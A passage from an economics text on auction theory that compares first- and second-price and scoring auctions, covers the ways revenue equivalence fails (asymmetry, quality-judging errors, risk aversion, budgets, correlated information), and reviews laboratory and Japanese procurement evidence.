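A bidder who imitates another type then gets the same expected payoff in both auctions. If type 0.6 bids like type 0.8, it wins 80% of the time in either format. It pays an average of 0.4 per win in the second-price auction and exactly 0.4 in the first-price auction, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16 in both. This is below the 0.18 it earns from its own bid. Since imitating another type never raises a bidder's expected payoff in the second-price auction, it never does in the first-price auction either.

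Szentes calls such strategies cost-equivalent and traces the idea to Vickrey. The method also works in reverse. In the standard case, the second-price bid is the rate at which the expected first-price payment rises with the chance of winning. The comparison of types 0.60 and 0.61 above applies this to evenly spread values.

The transformation can work even when values are correlated. In one example, values are evenly spread between 0 and an upper limit that no bidder knows. A high value is evidence of a high limit, and therefore of rivals with higher values. But a bidder with value 0.6 beats only rivals whose values are below 0.6, and these are evenly spread from 0 to 0.6 whatever the limit is. With two bidders, this bidder still bids 0.3 in the first-price auction.

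The transformation depends on whether a bidder and a lower type have the same beliefs about the rivals that the lower type's bid would beat. For values that tend to be high or low together, Szentes proves that having the same beliefs is both necessary and sufficient for the transformation to work between symmetric equilibria with increasing bids.

Szentes also applies the method to simultaneous auctions in which bidders know one another's values and choose their bids at random. In the "chopstick auction", two buyers compete for three objects, and each values two or three objects at 1 and a single object at 0. In a known first-price equilibrium, each buyer picks its three bids at random from the surface of a tetrahedron. If both buyers double all their bids, they form an equilibrium of the second-price version with the same expected revenue.

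Such games can have several equilibria, each with its own counterpart. When two buyers compete for two objects and each needs only one, an equilibrium with random bids yields an expected revenue of 1 in both formats. If the tie-breaking rule gives each buyer one object, both buyers bidding zero is also an equilibrium in both formats, with zero revenue. The same game has another first-price equilibrium that the theorem cannot transform, because the formula maps a range of first-price bids to the same second-price bid.

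In a scoring auction, the natural version of the method averages each type's effort and payment over its second-score wins and uses the resulting contract as that type's offer in the first-score auction. Under price-per-quality, the seller with *m* = 1 and *f* = 1 would offer an effort of 2.5 at a price of 5, which is its equilibrium offer.

The method fails under the quality-discount rule because the new offers would not preserve the chances of winning on which it relies. Firms C and D, for example, have the same break-even score. If each wins equally often against rivals with scores of 1.4 and 2.2, C's average contract has a score of about 1.816 and D's has a score of about 1.804. The lower score wins, so D would beat C in the first-score auction, although the two tie in the second-score auction.

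### Investing before the auction

Some sellers can spend money before the auction to lower their costs. The slopes of the payoff surface give the value per unit of a small cut, which is the chance of winning for the fixed cost and expected effort for the marginal cost. If two formats give every type the same interim outcome, each type has the same incentive to invest under both.

Suppose firm A can buy a machine that lowers its marginal cost from 0.05 to 0.04, and the score is quality minus price. The machine raises the firm's break-even score from 4 to 5.25 and its expected profit from 1.33 to about 2.30. The machine is therefore worth about 0.96 to firm A before either auction.

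This calculation assumes that rivals do not see the investment. If they saw it, they would still bid their break-even contracts in the second-score auction but might change their offers in the first-score auction. Rivals may also invest, which changes the distribution of types. If the rule gives both formats equal interim outcomes under every distribution, any pattern of hidden investment that is an equilibrium before one format is also an equilibrium before the other.

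*Auctions with Contract Design* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden investment that raises both a bidder's value and the quality the auctioneer receives. In its main example, online advertising, each advertiser designs its ad before bidding for a slot and bears the design cost even if it loses. The auctioneer cannot see how much the advertiser spent. It observes the winning ad's quality only after showing the ad, and may then pay the winner a reward for each unit of quality.

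Suppose an advertiser of type θ values the slot at θ with a cheap design and at 2θ with a costly one. The costly design also adds one unit of quality and costs 0.25 more. If the reward per unit is *t*, the advertiser chooses the costly design when

(chance of winning) × (θ + *t*) > 0.25.

The left side rises with θ, so every type above some threshold invests. With two advertisers, evenly spread types and no reward, the threshold is 0.50. A reward of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.31. With four advertisers and no reward, the threshold is about 0.71, because each advertiser is less likely to recover its investment.

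The payment rule does not appear in this condition because an advertiser that keeps the same bid has the same chance of winning and the same expected payment with either design. Bu and colleagues show that revenue equivalence follows for auctions in which the highest bid wins and only the winner pays. They assume that types come from the same distribution and that all bidders use the same strategy, with bids that rise with type. The same types invest in every such auction, and the auctioneer's expected revenue is the same, including the benefit from quality and the cost of the rewards.

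In the example with two advertisers and no reward, an advertiser of type 0.8 invests and has an expected payment of 0.515 in both the first-price and second-price auctions. It wins 80% of the time, so its first-price bid is 0.515/0.8, or about 0.64. Its second-price bid is 1.60, its full value with the costly design. As the type passes the threshold of 0.50, the second-price bid jumps from 0.50 to 1.00, while the first-price bid rises smoothly through 0.25.

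Bu and colleagues call the first-price bid a unique candidate and then check it against every combination of design and bid. Testing changes to only the design or only the bid is not sufficient. For example, type 0.6 earns 0.235 in equilibrium. It would earn 0.15 if it kept the costly design and bid like type 0.4, and 0.16 if it also switched to the cheap design. Changing both therefore earns more than changing the bid alone, but still less than the equilibrium strategy.

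When the reward is positive, the lowest type always loses the first-price auction, and Bu and colleagues show that it can bid anything from zero up to the expected reward for the cheap design. They also find that second-price auctions can have asymmetric equilibria, in which advertisers with the same distribution of types use different investment thresholds.

Because of the equivalence, the auctioneer's best reward per unit of quality is the same in both auctions. Bu and colleagues derive it for the second-price auction, where bids are simpler. As the number of bidders grows, the best reward approaches the full value of a unit of quality to the auctioneer.

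In Che's and Feffer's models, only the winner makes an effort, so losing sellers spend nothing on quality. If only the winning advertiser had to design an ad and there were no reward, every type above 0.25 would choose the costly design, whether it faced one rival or three. When all advertisers must design their ads first, a type of 0.6 chooses the costly design against one rival but not against three.

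## Where the assumptions fail

The proof of revenue equivalence first derives a formula in which a bidder's expected payment depends only on who wins and what the weakest type earns. It then applies the formula to two auctions that have the same winners and give the weakest type the same payoff. When bidders are unequal, or when the buyer misjudges quality, the formula still holds, but the two formats can have different winners or leave the weakest types with different payoffs. The formula itself can fail when bidders are risk-averse, face spending limits or have correlated information.

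### Unequal bidders

Suppose two bidders compete for one object, and everyone knows that one of them is likely to value it more. The weak bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the strong bidder's anywhere between 0 and 2. In a second-price auction, both still bid their values. For the first-price auction, Fang and Morris (2006), in *Multidimensional private value auctions*, give a formula that in this case becomes

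weak bidder: *b*(*v*) = (1 − √(1 − 0.75*v*²))/(0.75*v*),

strong bidder: *b*(*v*) = (√(1 + 0.75*v*²) − 1)/(0.75*v*).

| Value | Weak bidder's first-price bid | Strong bidder's first-price bid | Bid against an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Maskin and Riley (2000), in *Asymmetric Auctions*, explain the pattern by first supposing that every bidder bids half its value. A strong bidder with a value of 2 would then bid 1, although the weak bidder never bids more than 0.5. The strong bidder can bid less and still win, so it lowers its bids. Its bids are now closer together, so a small increase in the weak bidder's bid raises its chance of winning by more than before, and the weak bidder bids higher.

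As a result, a weak bidder with a value of 0.8 beats a strong bidder with a value of 1, who would win in a second-price auction.

| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bidder's chance of winning | 33% | 25% |
| Weak bidder's average profit | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Strong bidder's average profit | 0.507 | 0.583 |
| Seller's average revenue | 0.459 | 0.417 |

The payment formula explains why the seller gains even though the object sometimes goes to the bidder with the lower value. Averaged over a bidder's possible values, the formula implies that a sale to a weak bidder with value *v* adds 2*v* − 1 to expected revenue, and a sale to a strong bidder adds 2*v* − 2. A weak bidder with a value of 0.8 contributes 0.6, while a strong bidder with a value of 1 contributes nothing. The first-price auction raises revenue here because it favours the weak bidder.

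Maskin and Riley prove that, under a condition on the two distributions, strong bidders prefer the second-price or ascending auction and weak bidders prefer the first-price auction. They report that firms that saw themselves as strong wanted an open format for the American spectrum auctions. Local timber firms in the Pacific Northwest successfully lobbied against sealed first-price bids.

Other kinds of inequality favour the second-price auction. Suppose the strong bidder's value is always 2, and the weak bidder's is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The second-price auction earns 1 on average. In the first-price auction, the strong bidder can win half the time by bidding almost nothing, which keeps average revenue at or below 1/2. In an example from Vickrey's 1961 article, everyone knows that one bidder's value is *a*, while the other's is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The first-price auction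 earns more if *a* is above about 0.43 and less if it is below.

Revenue can differ even if the same bidder always wins. In another of Maskin and Riley's examples, the weak bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and the strong bidder's between 2 and 3. The strong bidder has so much to gain that it bids 1 in the first-price auction to guarantee a win. It also always wins the second-price auction, but there it pays the weak bidder's value, which averages 1/2. The strong bidder's lowest type therefore earns 1 in the first-price auction and 1.5 on average in the second-price auction, so the theorem's second premise fails.

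According to *Asymmetric Auctions with Resale*, letting the winner resell the object to the loser restores a clear revenue ranking if the value distributions meet a standard regularity condition. The first-price auction then earns more than the second-price auction.

All these examples also apply to scoring auctions with quasilinear rules if break-even scores replace values. In the first-score auction, a seller known to be strong bids a less demanding score and can lose to a less efficient rival.

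### Errors in judging quality

Reviewers may disagree about the quality of a proposal, so a seller cannot be sure what score its offer will receive. Sano and Tsuruoka study two sellers whose costs depend on one private number each, drawn from the same distribution. A seller that offers quality *q* at price *p* receives the score

*q* − *p* + error.

The errors do not depend on the offers, and the buyer receives the true quality. In this version of the second-score auction, only the price adjusts.

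The errors do not affect the quality a seller offers, because the seller's chance of winning still depends only on its intended score, *q* − *p*.

In the second-score auction, the errors have the same effect as adding a random amount ε to the rival's intended score *r*, where ε is the rival's error minus the seller's own. A seller with break-even score *k* earns *k* − (*r* + ε) when it wins. If it bids *k*, it wins exactly when this profit is positive, so break-even bidding is still a dominant strategy, whatever the distribution of errors and however many rivals there are.

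First-score bids do change. Sano and Tsuruoka solve the case in which ε is equally likely to be anywhere between −1/(2β) and 1/(2β), so a higher β means more precise evaluation. They assume that this range is at least as wide as the range of break-even scores. Any seller then has some chance of beating any other. If rivals' intended scores average *r̄*, a seller that bids *s* has an expected profit of

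(1/2 + β(*s* − *r̄*)) · (*k* − *s*).

This is highest at *s* = (*k* + *r̄* − 1/(2β))/2. In equilibrium, the average of these bids must itself be *r̄*, so *r̄* = μ − 1/(2β), where μ is the average break-even score. The equilibrium bid is then

*s*(*k*) = (*k* + μ − 1/β)/2.

Suppose break-even scores are again evenly spread from 0 to 6, and ε lies between −3 and 3. Each seller then bids *k*/2 − 1.5, rather than the *k*/2 it would bid without errors. Firm A, with a break-even score of 4, still offers quality 10 but now asks for 9.5 instead of 8. It asks for more because scoring below a rival no longer guarantees losing to that rival. Even a seller with a break-even score of 0 asks for 1.5 more than its cost, since the errors give it a one-in-four chance of winning.

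First-score bids are also closer together than break-even scores, so the errors determine the winner more often. Firm A's break-even score is one point higher than firm B's, but its first-score bid is only half a point higher. A beats B 67% of the time in the second-score auction and 58% in the first-score auction.

| | No errors, either format | Errors, second-score | Errors, first-score |
|---|---|---|---|
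| Winner's average break-even score | 4.00 | 3.81 | 3.50 |
| Buyer's average payoff | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| Weakest type's expected profit | 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

With errors, the buyer gets about 1.13 more from the second-score auction because both premises of the theorem fail. About 0.63 of this comes from choosing better sellers, and 0.50 comes from paying less to the weakest type, whose profit is part of every other type's profit.

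Sano and Tsuruoka also give general conditions for ranking the formats. Their baseline assumptions include the wide range of errors and two restrictions on the shape of the distribution of break-even scores. The even spread satisfies both restrictions.

| The second-score auction gives | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| A more efficient choice of seller and higher quality | None |
| A higher average score | Any one of: the range of ε is at least √2 times the range of break-even scores; their distribution is symmetric; their average is in the lowest 29% of their range |
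| A lower average price | As for the score, and a more efficient seller's chosen quality must not cost more to supply |

The quality result relies on sellers differing in only one cost parameter, which ensures that a more efficient seller never supplies lower quality. If sellers differ in two cost parameters, one can have a higher break-even score than another and still supply lower quality, so choosing more efficient sellers need not raise quality.

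The last condition in the table holds if sellers differ only in their fixed costs, but it can fail if they differ in marginal cost. For example, if quality *q* costs *m* · *q*², a seller chooses a quality that costs 1/(4*m*) to supply, so more efficient sellers spend more. These sellers win more often in the second-score auction, which can raise the average price.

For other error distributions, there is generally no formula for the first-score bids. Sano and Tsuruoka show that the second-score auction still chooses sellers more efficiently than the first-score auction if a one-point rise in the break-even score raises the first-score bid by no more than one point.

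### Private hints about a rival

Bidders may also know something about a particular rival. A road builder, for instance, may know roughly how busy a competitor is. Fang and Morris study two bidders whose values are independent and come from the same distribution. Each knows its own value and receives a private, noisy signal about the other's.

Bidders ignore signals about their rivals' values in a second-price auction and bid their own values, but they use these signals in a first-price auction. A bidder with a medium value who expects a strong rival may then outbid one with a high value who expects a weak rival, so the object goes to the bidder who values it less. Better information can make this more likely, although it no longer happens once each bidder knows the other's value exactly.

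A first-price auction may have no equilibrium. Fang and Morris prove this for the case where values can only be high or low and one bidder receives a more accurate signal than the other. An equilibrium then exists only for exceptional combinations of the values, probabilities and accuracies. For all other combinations, no equilibrium exists, so revenue equivalence cannot be used to derive equilibrium bids.

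Either auction format can earn more revenue when the assumptions fail. Suppose two bidders' values are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and each bidder learns whether the other's value is above or below 1/2. If both values are in the same half, the formats earn the same on average. If they are in different halves, the bidder with the higher value bids high in the first-price auction to avoid losing. That auction then earns about 0.39 on average, compared with 0.25 in the second-price auction. Across all cases, the first-price auction averages about 0.40 and the second-price auction 0.33.

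Now suppose each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each signal is right 75% of the time. In the first-price auction, a bidder with value 0 bids 0. A bidder with value 1 bids at random, below 0.08 if its signal suggests a weak rival and between 0.08 and 0.60 if it suggests a strong one. Average revenue is about 0.17 in the first-price auction and 0.25 in the second-price auction. Without the signals, it would be 0.25 in both, so the difference comes from the signals rather than from the gap between the two possible values.

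In both formats in this example, a bidder with value 1 always beats one with value 0, and a bidder with value 0 earns nothing. The theorem's two premises hold, but its conclusion does not, because the copying argument fails. A bidder's value affects the signal its rival receives, and so the rival's bid. The chance that a given bid wins therefore depends on the value of the bidder who makes it.

Bidders may also be willing to pay to learn about a rival's value in a first-price auction, if the information is cheap enough, but not in a second-price auction.

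### Risk aversion

When a risk-neutral bidder's value rises by one cent, its expected payoff rises by one cent times its chance of winning. For a risk-averse bidder, an extra cent matters more after a small gain than after a large one. The rise in its payoff therefore also depends on what it pays when it wins, so the formula for its expected payoff now depends on the payment rule.

Suppose two bidders have values independently and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and each maximizes the expected square root of its profit. In the second-price auction, they still bid their values. In the first-price auction, they bid two thirds of their values, instead of the half they would bid if they were risk-neutral. A bidder with value 0.6 therefore bids 0.40 instead of 0.30, giving up some profit if it wins for a better chance of winning. Average revenue is 4/9 in the first-price auction and 1/3 in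 the second-price auction.

This effect has the same direction whenever bidders are alike and have independent values. Holt, Riley and Samuelson, and Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, established this under increasingly broad assumptions. Even a risk-averse seller should prefer the first-price auction. Bidders don't necessarily lose from the higher bids, because they also face less uncertainty about the price. Maskin and Riley's 2000 paper cites a result by Matthews that bidders are indifferent between the formats if their aversion to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth.

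In a quasilinear first-score auction, risk-averse sellers would offer better scores. With the same square-root preferences and no errors in judging quality, firm A would offer quality 10 at a price of about 7.33 instead of 8.

### Spending limits

A bidder may value an object at more than they can pay. *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Che and Gale, 1998) studies bidders who privately know both their value and their budget. With absolute spending limits, the first-price auction gives higher expected revenue and total surplus than the second-price auction. The revenue ranking also holds when bidders have access to credit.

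This is because the limits restrict bidders to different degrees in the two formats. A second-price bidder usually pays much less than its value but wants to bid the full value, so the limit often lowers its bid. A first-price bidder already wants to bid less than its value, so the same limit may not change its bid.

Suppose each of two bidders is known to value the object at 1. Without spending limits, first-price and second-price auctions would both earn 1. Now suppose the bidders' budgets are evenly spread from 0 to 1. In the second-price auction, each bids its whole budget, and average revenue is 1/3. In the first-price auction, a bidder with a budget *w* of up to 1/2 also bids all of it, but pays its own bid if it wins. A bidder with a larger budget bids 1 − 1/(4*w*), which is about 0.69 for a budget of 0.8. Average revenue is 7/12, or about 0.58.

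The copying argument fails when bidders have limited budgets, because a bidder with a low budget cannot copy a bid it cannot afford. Two bidders with the same value can therefore have different expected payoffs, depending on their budgets.

### Correlated information

Bidders for an oil field or a painting may have related information about its value. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) allows a bidder's payoff to depend on its own tastes, the tastes of others and the object's qualities. The paper also assumes that the bidders' information is affiliated, which roughly means that favourable information for one bidder makes favourable information for the others more likely.

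In their model, the ascending auction has the highest average price. If bidders are risk-neutral, the second-price auction comes next and the first-price auction has the lowest. Some of these prices can be equal, as in the earlier example from Szentes where bidders don't know the upper limit of the values.

The seller earns more in the second-price auction because the price depends on the rival's information. Suppose two bidders, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, make the same bid. The bidder with the higher value expects stronger rivals, so it expects to pay more when it wins, and part of the benefit of its higher value goes to the seller. In a first-price auction, both bidders would pay the same amount if they won.

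For example, suppose each of two bidders knows its own value between 0 and 1, and the probability density of a pair of values *x* and *y* is proportional to 1 + *xy*. High values then tend to occur together. When a bidder with value 0.6 wins, it pays about 0.315 on average in the second-price auction and 0.312 in the first-price auction. With independent, uniformly distributed values, it would pay 0.30 on average in both.

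An ascending auction also lets the remaining bidders learn from the prices at which others drop out. When this information affects what the object is worth to them, the price depends on more of the bidders' information. For a similar reason, Milgrom and Weber find that a seller can raise the average price by always sharing expert assessments of the object's quality with the bidders.

### The same worst case

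A seller may not know what information its bidders have. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2019), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence*, therefore compare auctions by their revenue guarantees. An auction's revenue guarantee is the lowest average revenue it can produce, for a fixed symmetric distribution of bidders' values, across all the information bidders might have and all equilibria.

In the paper's main example, an object has the same value to both bidders, and that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both know the value, they bid it, and the seller earns 1/2 on average in either format. If only one knows it, the seller earns 1/3 on average in the first-price auction. In the second-price auction, the informed bidder bids the true value, so the uninformed bidder gains nothing whatever it bids. Its bid still affects the price, so the seller's average revenue can be anything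 from 0 to 1/2.

Revenue in the first-price auction is lowest when one bidder, chosen at random, sees the object's true value and the other sees a smaller number. Neither bidder knows which number it has seen. The smaller number is drawn at random so that the two signals are independent.

When the object's value equals the highest signal, bidding one's own signal is an equilibrium in the second-price auction. A bidder who bids more wins additional auctions only when its rival's signal is higher than its own. In those auctions, the rival's signal is both the true value and the price, so the bidder gains nothing. The bidders act as if their signals were independent private values, even though the object may be worth more than a bidder's signal.

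The first-price bids now follow from ordinary revenue equivalence. A bidder with signal *s* bids the average of its rival's signal, given that the rival's signal is lower than *s*, which is *s*/3 for this distribution. Both formats earn 1/6, and no other information or equilibrium makes the first-price auction earn less.

Bergemann and colleagues show that the first-price auction has the highest revenue guarantee in a class of auctions where the highest bid wins, including the second-price and all-pay auctions. If the seller considers every equilibrium, the second-price auction's guarantee is lower, because one bidder may bid very high while the others effectively stay out.

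The first-price, second-price and ascending auctions have the same guarantee under three restrictions:

- The object is worth the same to every bidder.
- The bidders' information is symmetric and affiliated.
- All bidders use the same strategy, with bids that rise with their signals.

Under these restrictions, Milgrom and Weber's ranking implies that the first-price auction never earns more than the other two. All three earn the same in the first-price auction's worst case, so this must also be the worst case for the other two. Their average revenues can differ when the information is more favourable.

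The comparison also depends on bidders being uncertain about what the object is worth to them. If they know their own values and use undominated strategies, second-price revenue does not depend on what they know about their rivals. The second-price auction's guarantee is then at least as high as the first-price auction's, and it can be higher. In Fang and Morris's example with two possible values, private signals reduce first-price revenue from 0.25 to 0.17 and leave second-price revenue unchanged.

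## Evidence from experiments, procurement data and learning algorithms

Economists can use revenue equivalence to infer a seller's bid only if sellers bid optimally against one another. Laboratory experiments can test this directly, because the experimenter sets each seller's costs and can calculate the bids that the theory predicts. In real auctions, outsiders cannot see a firm's costs, so economists usually estimate them by assuming that firms bid optimally.

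### A scoring auction in the laboratory

In *Bidding on price and quality*, Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues (2023) ran first-score auctions with students in Milan. Two sellers competed in each auction. Quality *q* cost a seller *q*²/(4θ), where θ was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Each seller knew only its own θ. An offer of quality *q* at price *p* scored 50 + 2*q* − *p*, and the higher score won.

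This rule is quasilinear, so Asker and Cantillon's method gives the equilibrium bids. A seller's best quality is 4θ, and its break-even score is 50 + 4θ. Its offer should score 52 + 2θ, the average break-even score of a weaker rival. For example, a seller with θ = 5 should offer quality 20 at a price of 28. That offer scores 62 and earns a profit of 8 if it wins.

The experiment also included four simpler auctions. In two of them, sellers chose a single number, either a price for a fixed quality of 16 or a quality for a fixed price of 32. In the other two, sellers chose both price and quality but had only two options for one of them. They could offer quality 9 or 40 at any price, or charge 12 or 65 for any quality. Each of the five auctions had 72 students, who played 15 rounds against changing opponents.

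Each unit of quality earned 2 points in the score but was worth about 2.86 to the buyer, which follows Che's advice to understate the value of quality. The experimenters chose the 2-point weight, and the fixed numbers in the simpler auctions, to give the buyer the best expected result in equilibrium.

| Sellers chose | Buyer's share of the possible surplus, predicted | Buyer's share, observed | Average score compared with prediction | Seconds per bid |
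|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 38% | 43% | +1% | 27 |
| Quality only | 55% | 66% | +4% | 35 |
| Price, and one of two qualities | 63% | 60% | −6% | 60 |
| Quality, and one of two prices | 70% | 62% | −9% | 71 |
| Price and quality freely | 71% | 62% | −14% | 97 |

In theory, the buyer should have done best when sellers chose both price and quality, but it did at least as well when they competed on quality alone. As predicted, the buyer did worst in the price-only auction.

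When sellers chose both price and quality, total surplus was also lower than predicted, at 82% of the maximum instead of 91%. In equilibrium, the lower-cost seller always wins, but in the laboratory the higher-cost seller sometimes won. This lost about 6% of the possible surplus, compared with under 2% when sellers chose only quality. The loss from sellers supplying inefficient quality levels was about as large as the theory predicted.

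### What the sellers got wrong

The students broadly followed the theory, since sellers with lower costs offered better scores. But when they chose both price and quality freely, they offered more quality than predicted and raised their prices by even more, so their scores were lower than predicted. They improved with practice, with scores about 7.5% below the prediction over the last five rounds, compared with 14% over the whole experiment.

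Misjudging rivals could explain the low scores but not the errors in quality, because under a quasilinear rule a seller's best quality depends only on its own costs. The students could also test offers on screen and see the score, cost and profit of each. Camboni and colleagues found that a model fits these bids better when its sellers underestimate how steeply the cost of quality rises.

Their main explanation is that choosing two numbers at once is harder than choosing one. To measure the errors, they fitted a quantal response model, in which sellers sometimes choose bids that aren't the best but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of a bid *b* is proportional to

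exp(expected utility of *b* / μ).

Sellers almost always choose the best bid when μ is close to zero, and they make more mistakes as μ rises. Estimated μ was 0.42 and 0.78 in the auctions where sellers chose one number, 0.86 and 1.04 where they chose two numbers but one had only two options, and 1.22 where they chose both freely. Estimated risk aversion was nearly the same in all five auctions, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

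Errors of this kind tend to lower scores because offering too high a score can reduce profit more than offering too low a score. If θ is continuous, the best score for the strongest seller (θ = 10) is 72, which beats every rival and earns 18. A score of 74 also always wins but earns only 16. A score of 70 earns 20 when it wins, which happens 89% of the time, for an average of 17.8. The seller is therefore more likely to offer 70 than 74. Risk aversion raises scores, as in an ordinary first-price auction, and this outweighed the effect of errors when sellers competed on quality alone.

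The model fits worst where sellers made the most errors. On a scale where 0 is random bidding and 1 is a perfect match to the observed frequencies, it scores between 0.73 and 0.83 in the four simpler auctions but only 0.38 when sellers chose both numbers freely. The evidence therefore supports the link between complexity and errors better than it supports the model's explanation of those errors.

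Camboni and colleagues' fitted model also implies that a buyer should respond by raising the score's weight on quality from 2 to 2.4, which is still less than the 2.86 that quality is worth to the buyer. This would increase the buyer's expected payoff only from 34.3 to 35.4, while a well-designed auction on quality alone would increase it to 39.3, so the number of choices that sellers face matters more here than the exact weights.

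Camboni and colleagues used data on Californian highway contracts, collected by Lewis and Bajari, to see whether experienced contractors bid as erratically as the laboratory bidders. After accounting for costs and differences between bidders, they could not explain 28% of the variation in quality bids in the laboratory. A similar analysis left 30% unexplained in California. The match is suggestive, but the Californian figure may include real cost differences that the data do not show. For example, a contractor might offer to finish a project unusually quickly because it has idle equipment nearby.

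### How the weights affect mistakes

The weight on quality can also change how much harm bidding errors do. Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, in *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*, ran an experiment with 90 students at Luiss, a university in Rome. Groups of five competed for 11 rounds and learned no results until the end. The experimenters assigned each seller a quality *q* between 0 and 1, which gave the seller a cost of 1/4 + 3*q*²/4. The seller chose only a discount *r* from a maximum price of 1.

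One scoring rule gave quality a weight of 2/3 and the discount a weight of 1/3, while the other reversed the weights. In equilibrium, the seller with the best break-even score always wins under both rules. In the experiment, that seller won 95% of the auctions under the quality-heavy rule but only 43% under the price-heavy rule.

Yet sellers bid closer to equilibrium under the price-heavy rule. Albano and colleagues suggest this is because a mistake in the discount changes the score twice as much under that rule, so sellers have more reason to avoid mistakes.

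Sellers' break-even scores explain why smaller mistakes still produced more wrong winners under the price-heavy rule. Under the quality-heavy rule, sellers with qualities of 0.3 and 0.4 have break-even scores of 0.428 and 0.477. Under the price-heavy rule, the higher-quality seller's extra cost almost exactly offsets its advantage, so the scores are 0.555 and 0.553, and even a tiny bidding error can change the winner.

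Albano and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. For mistakes of a given size, the price-heavy rule made the right bidder about 71 percentage points less likely to win. Mistakes were smaller under that rule, which raised the probability by about 20 points, though this estimate is less certain. The net effect was a fall of 51 points.

These figures measure how often the wrong seller won, not how much the buyer lost as a result. Under the price-heavy rule, the second-best seller won another 42% of auctions and was often almost as good as the best. The rules could therefore differ much less in lost value than the gap between 95% and 43% suggests.

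### The missing comparison

Neither experiment included a second-score auction. Camboni and colleagues cite one that did, Bichler's 2000 experiment, in which participants traded a financial option whose volatility represented quality. It compared sealed first-score, sealed second-score and open first-score auctions with an auction on a single attribute. The buyer did better in the scoring auctions, and efficiency was similar. Camboni and colleagues do not report how the first-score and second-score results compared.

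Two experiments used ascending auctions, which are closer to the second-score format. Chen-Ritzo and co-authors had sellers bid on price, quality and delivery time without telling them the full scoring rule. The auction benefited both sides, but by less than predicted. In Strecker's experiment, fully disclosing the scoring rule made the auction more efficient but did not make the buyer better off.

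None of these results shows whether sellers in a sealed second-score auction bid their break-even contracts. To bid this way, a seller has to find its best combination of price and quality, which the students in Milan had trouble doing.

### Recovering costs from real bids

Economists who study real auctions usually work backwards from bids to costs, a method called structural estimation. Nakabayashi and Hirose (2016), in *Structural Estimation of the Scoring Auction Model*, show how to do this for a wide range of scoring rules. Under a price-per-quality rule, a seller that bids optimally against *n* − 1 rivals satisfies two equations:

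cost = price − quality · (1 − *G*(*s*)) / ((*n* − 1) · *g*(*s*)),

marginal cost of quality = *s*.

Here *s* is the seller's ratio of price to quality, *G*(*s*) is the probability that a given rival offers a lower ratio, and *g*(*s*) is the density of rivals' ratios at *s*. An economist can estimate *G* and *g* from the recorded bids. The first equation then gives the seller's cost, and the second gives its marginal cost.

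In the earlier price-per-quality example, with costs of *m* · *q*² + *f*, the economist can recover a seller's private values of *m* and *f* from one offer and the distribution of rivals' bids. Suppose one of the two sellers offers quality 1.581 at a price of 5, a ratio of 3.162. No rival offers a lower ratio, so *G* is 0, and *g* is about 1.054. The first equation gives a cost of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The second gives a marginal cost of 3.162, which implies *m* = 1. The variable cost is then 2.5, so *f* must be 1.

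Now suppose the same seller makes a mistake and asks for a ratio of 3.3, offering quality 1.65 at a price of about 5.45. The same two equations give *m* = 1 and *f* = 1.45. The economist would conclude that the seller has higher fixed costs and is bidding optimally, because nothing in the bid reveals the error. Such estimates therefore cannot confirm that sellers bid according to the theory.

Bids can still contradict the model. Nakabayashi and Hirose point out that, at a given quality, the estimated cost must rise with the ratio a seller offers. If it fell over some range, the bids could not come from the assumed equilibrium. But many kinds of suboptimal bidding would pass this test.

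Economists can also test whether sellers bid optimally by comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders. If the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to costs, the estimated distribution of costs should stay the same. A difference could mean that sellers don't bid optimally, that they are risk-averse, or that the economist has assumed the wrong cost function. Under a quasilinear scoring rule, however, the comparison cannot detect a wrong cost function, because each seller offers the same quality however many rivals it has.

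A bid with a price and one quality level provides only two equations, so it can identify at most two private parameters. If quality is capped, a seller at the cap might have offered more, so its marginal cost of quality could be anything up to *s*.

### Simulated changes to Japanese construction auctions

Nakabayashi and Hirose applied the method to 5,142 auctions that Japan's infrastructure ministry held for civil engineering projects between 2010 and 2014. On average, about ten firms took part in each auction. The ministry awarded each contract to the firm with the most quality points per yen, which is equivalent to the lowest price per quality point.

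They estimated each firm's costs and then calculated what would have happened under other rules. The table gives their results when costs are assumed to rise with the square of quality. The two other cost functions they assumed give similar results for the first two rows.

| Simulated change | Quality per yen | Winner's profit | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-score format | +0.7% | −2.3% | −0.05% |
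| Quasilinear rule, second-score format | +0.7% | −4.0% | +0.06% |
| Lowest price wins, quality fixed at 160 points | −1.0% | +2.6% | Fixed |
| Lowest price wins, quality fixed at 130 points | −7.7% | −30.8% | Fixed |

The first row agrees with the predicted directions for a price-per-quality rule, a better average score but slightly less quality.

The size of the buyer's gain is harder to interpret. Quality per yen is the inverse of price per unit of quality, so its average rises when results vary more, even if the average price per unit stays the same. Results vary more in the simulated second-score auctions, with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean instead of 8.5%. A rough calculation suggests that this extra variation alone could raise average quality per yen by about 0.7%. Using the same data, Hanazono and colleagues (2016) report the same percentages as a fall in average price per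 unit of quality, although the two averages would not normally change by equal amounts.

The fall in profits does not contradict Feffer's result that the two formats give sellers the same expected profit under this rule. Feffer's cost function is *m* · *q*^η + *f*, whereas Nakabayashi and Hirose use (*q* + θ₁)^β + θ₀, with θ₁ and θ₀ as the private numbers. With β = 2, a seller that must deliver ratio *s* earns

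*s*²/4 − θ₁ · *s* − θ₀.

Two sellers that break even at the same ratio can therefore bid differently in the first-score auction, as firms C and D do under the quality-discount rule, and the two formats may have different winners.

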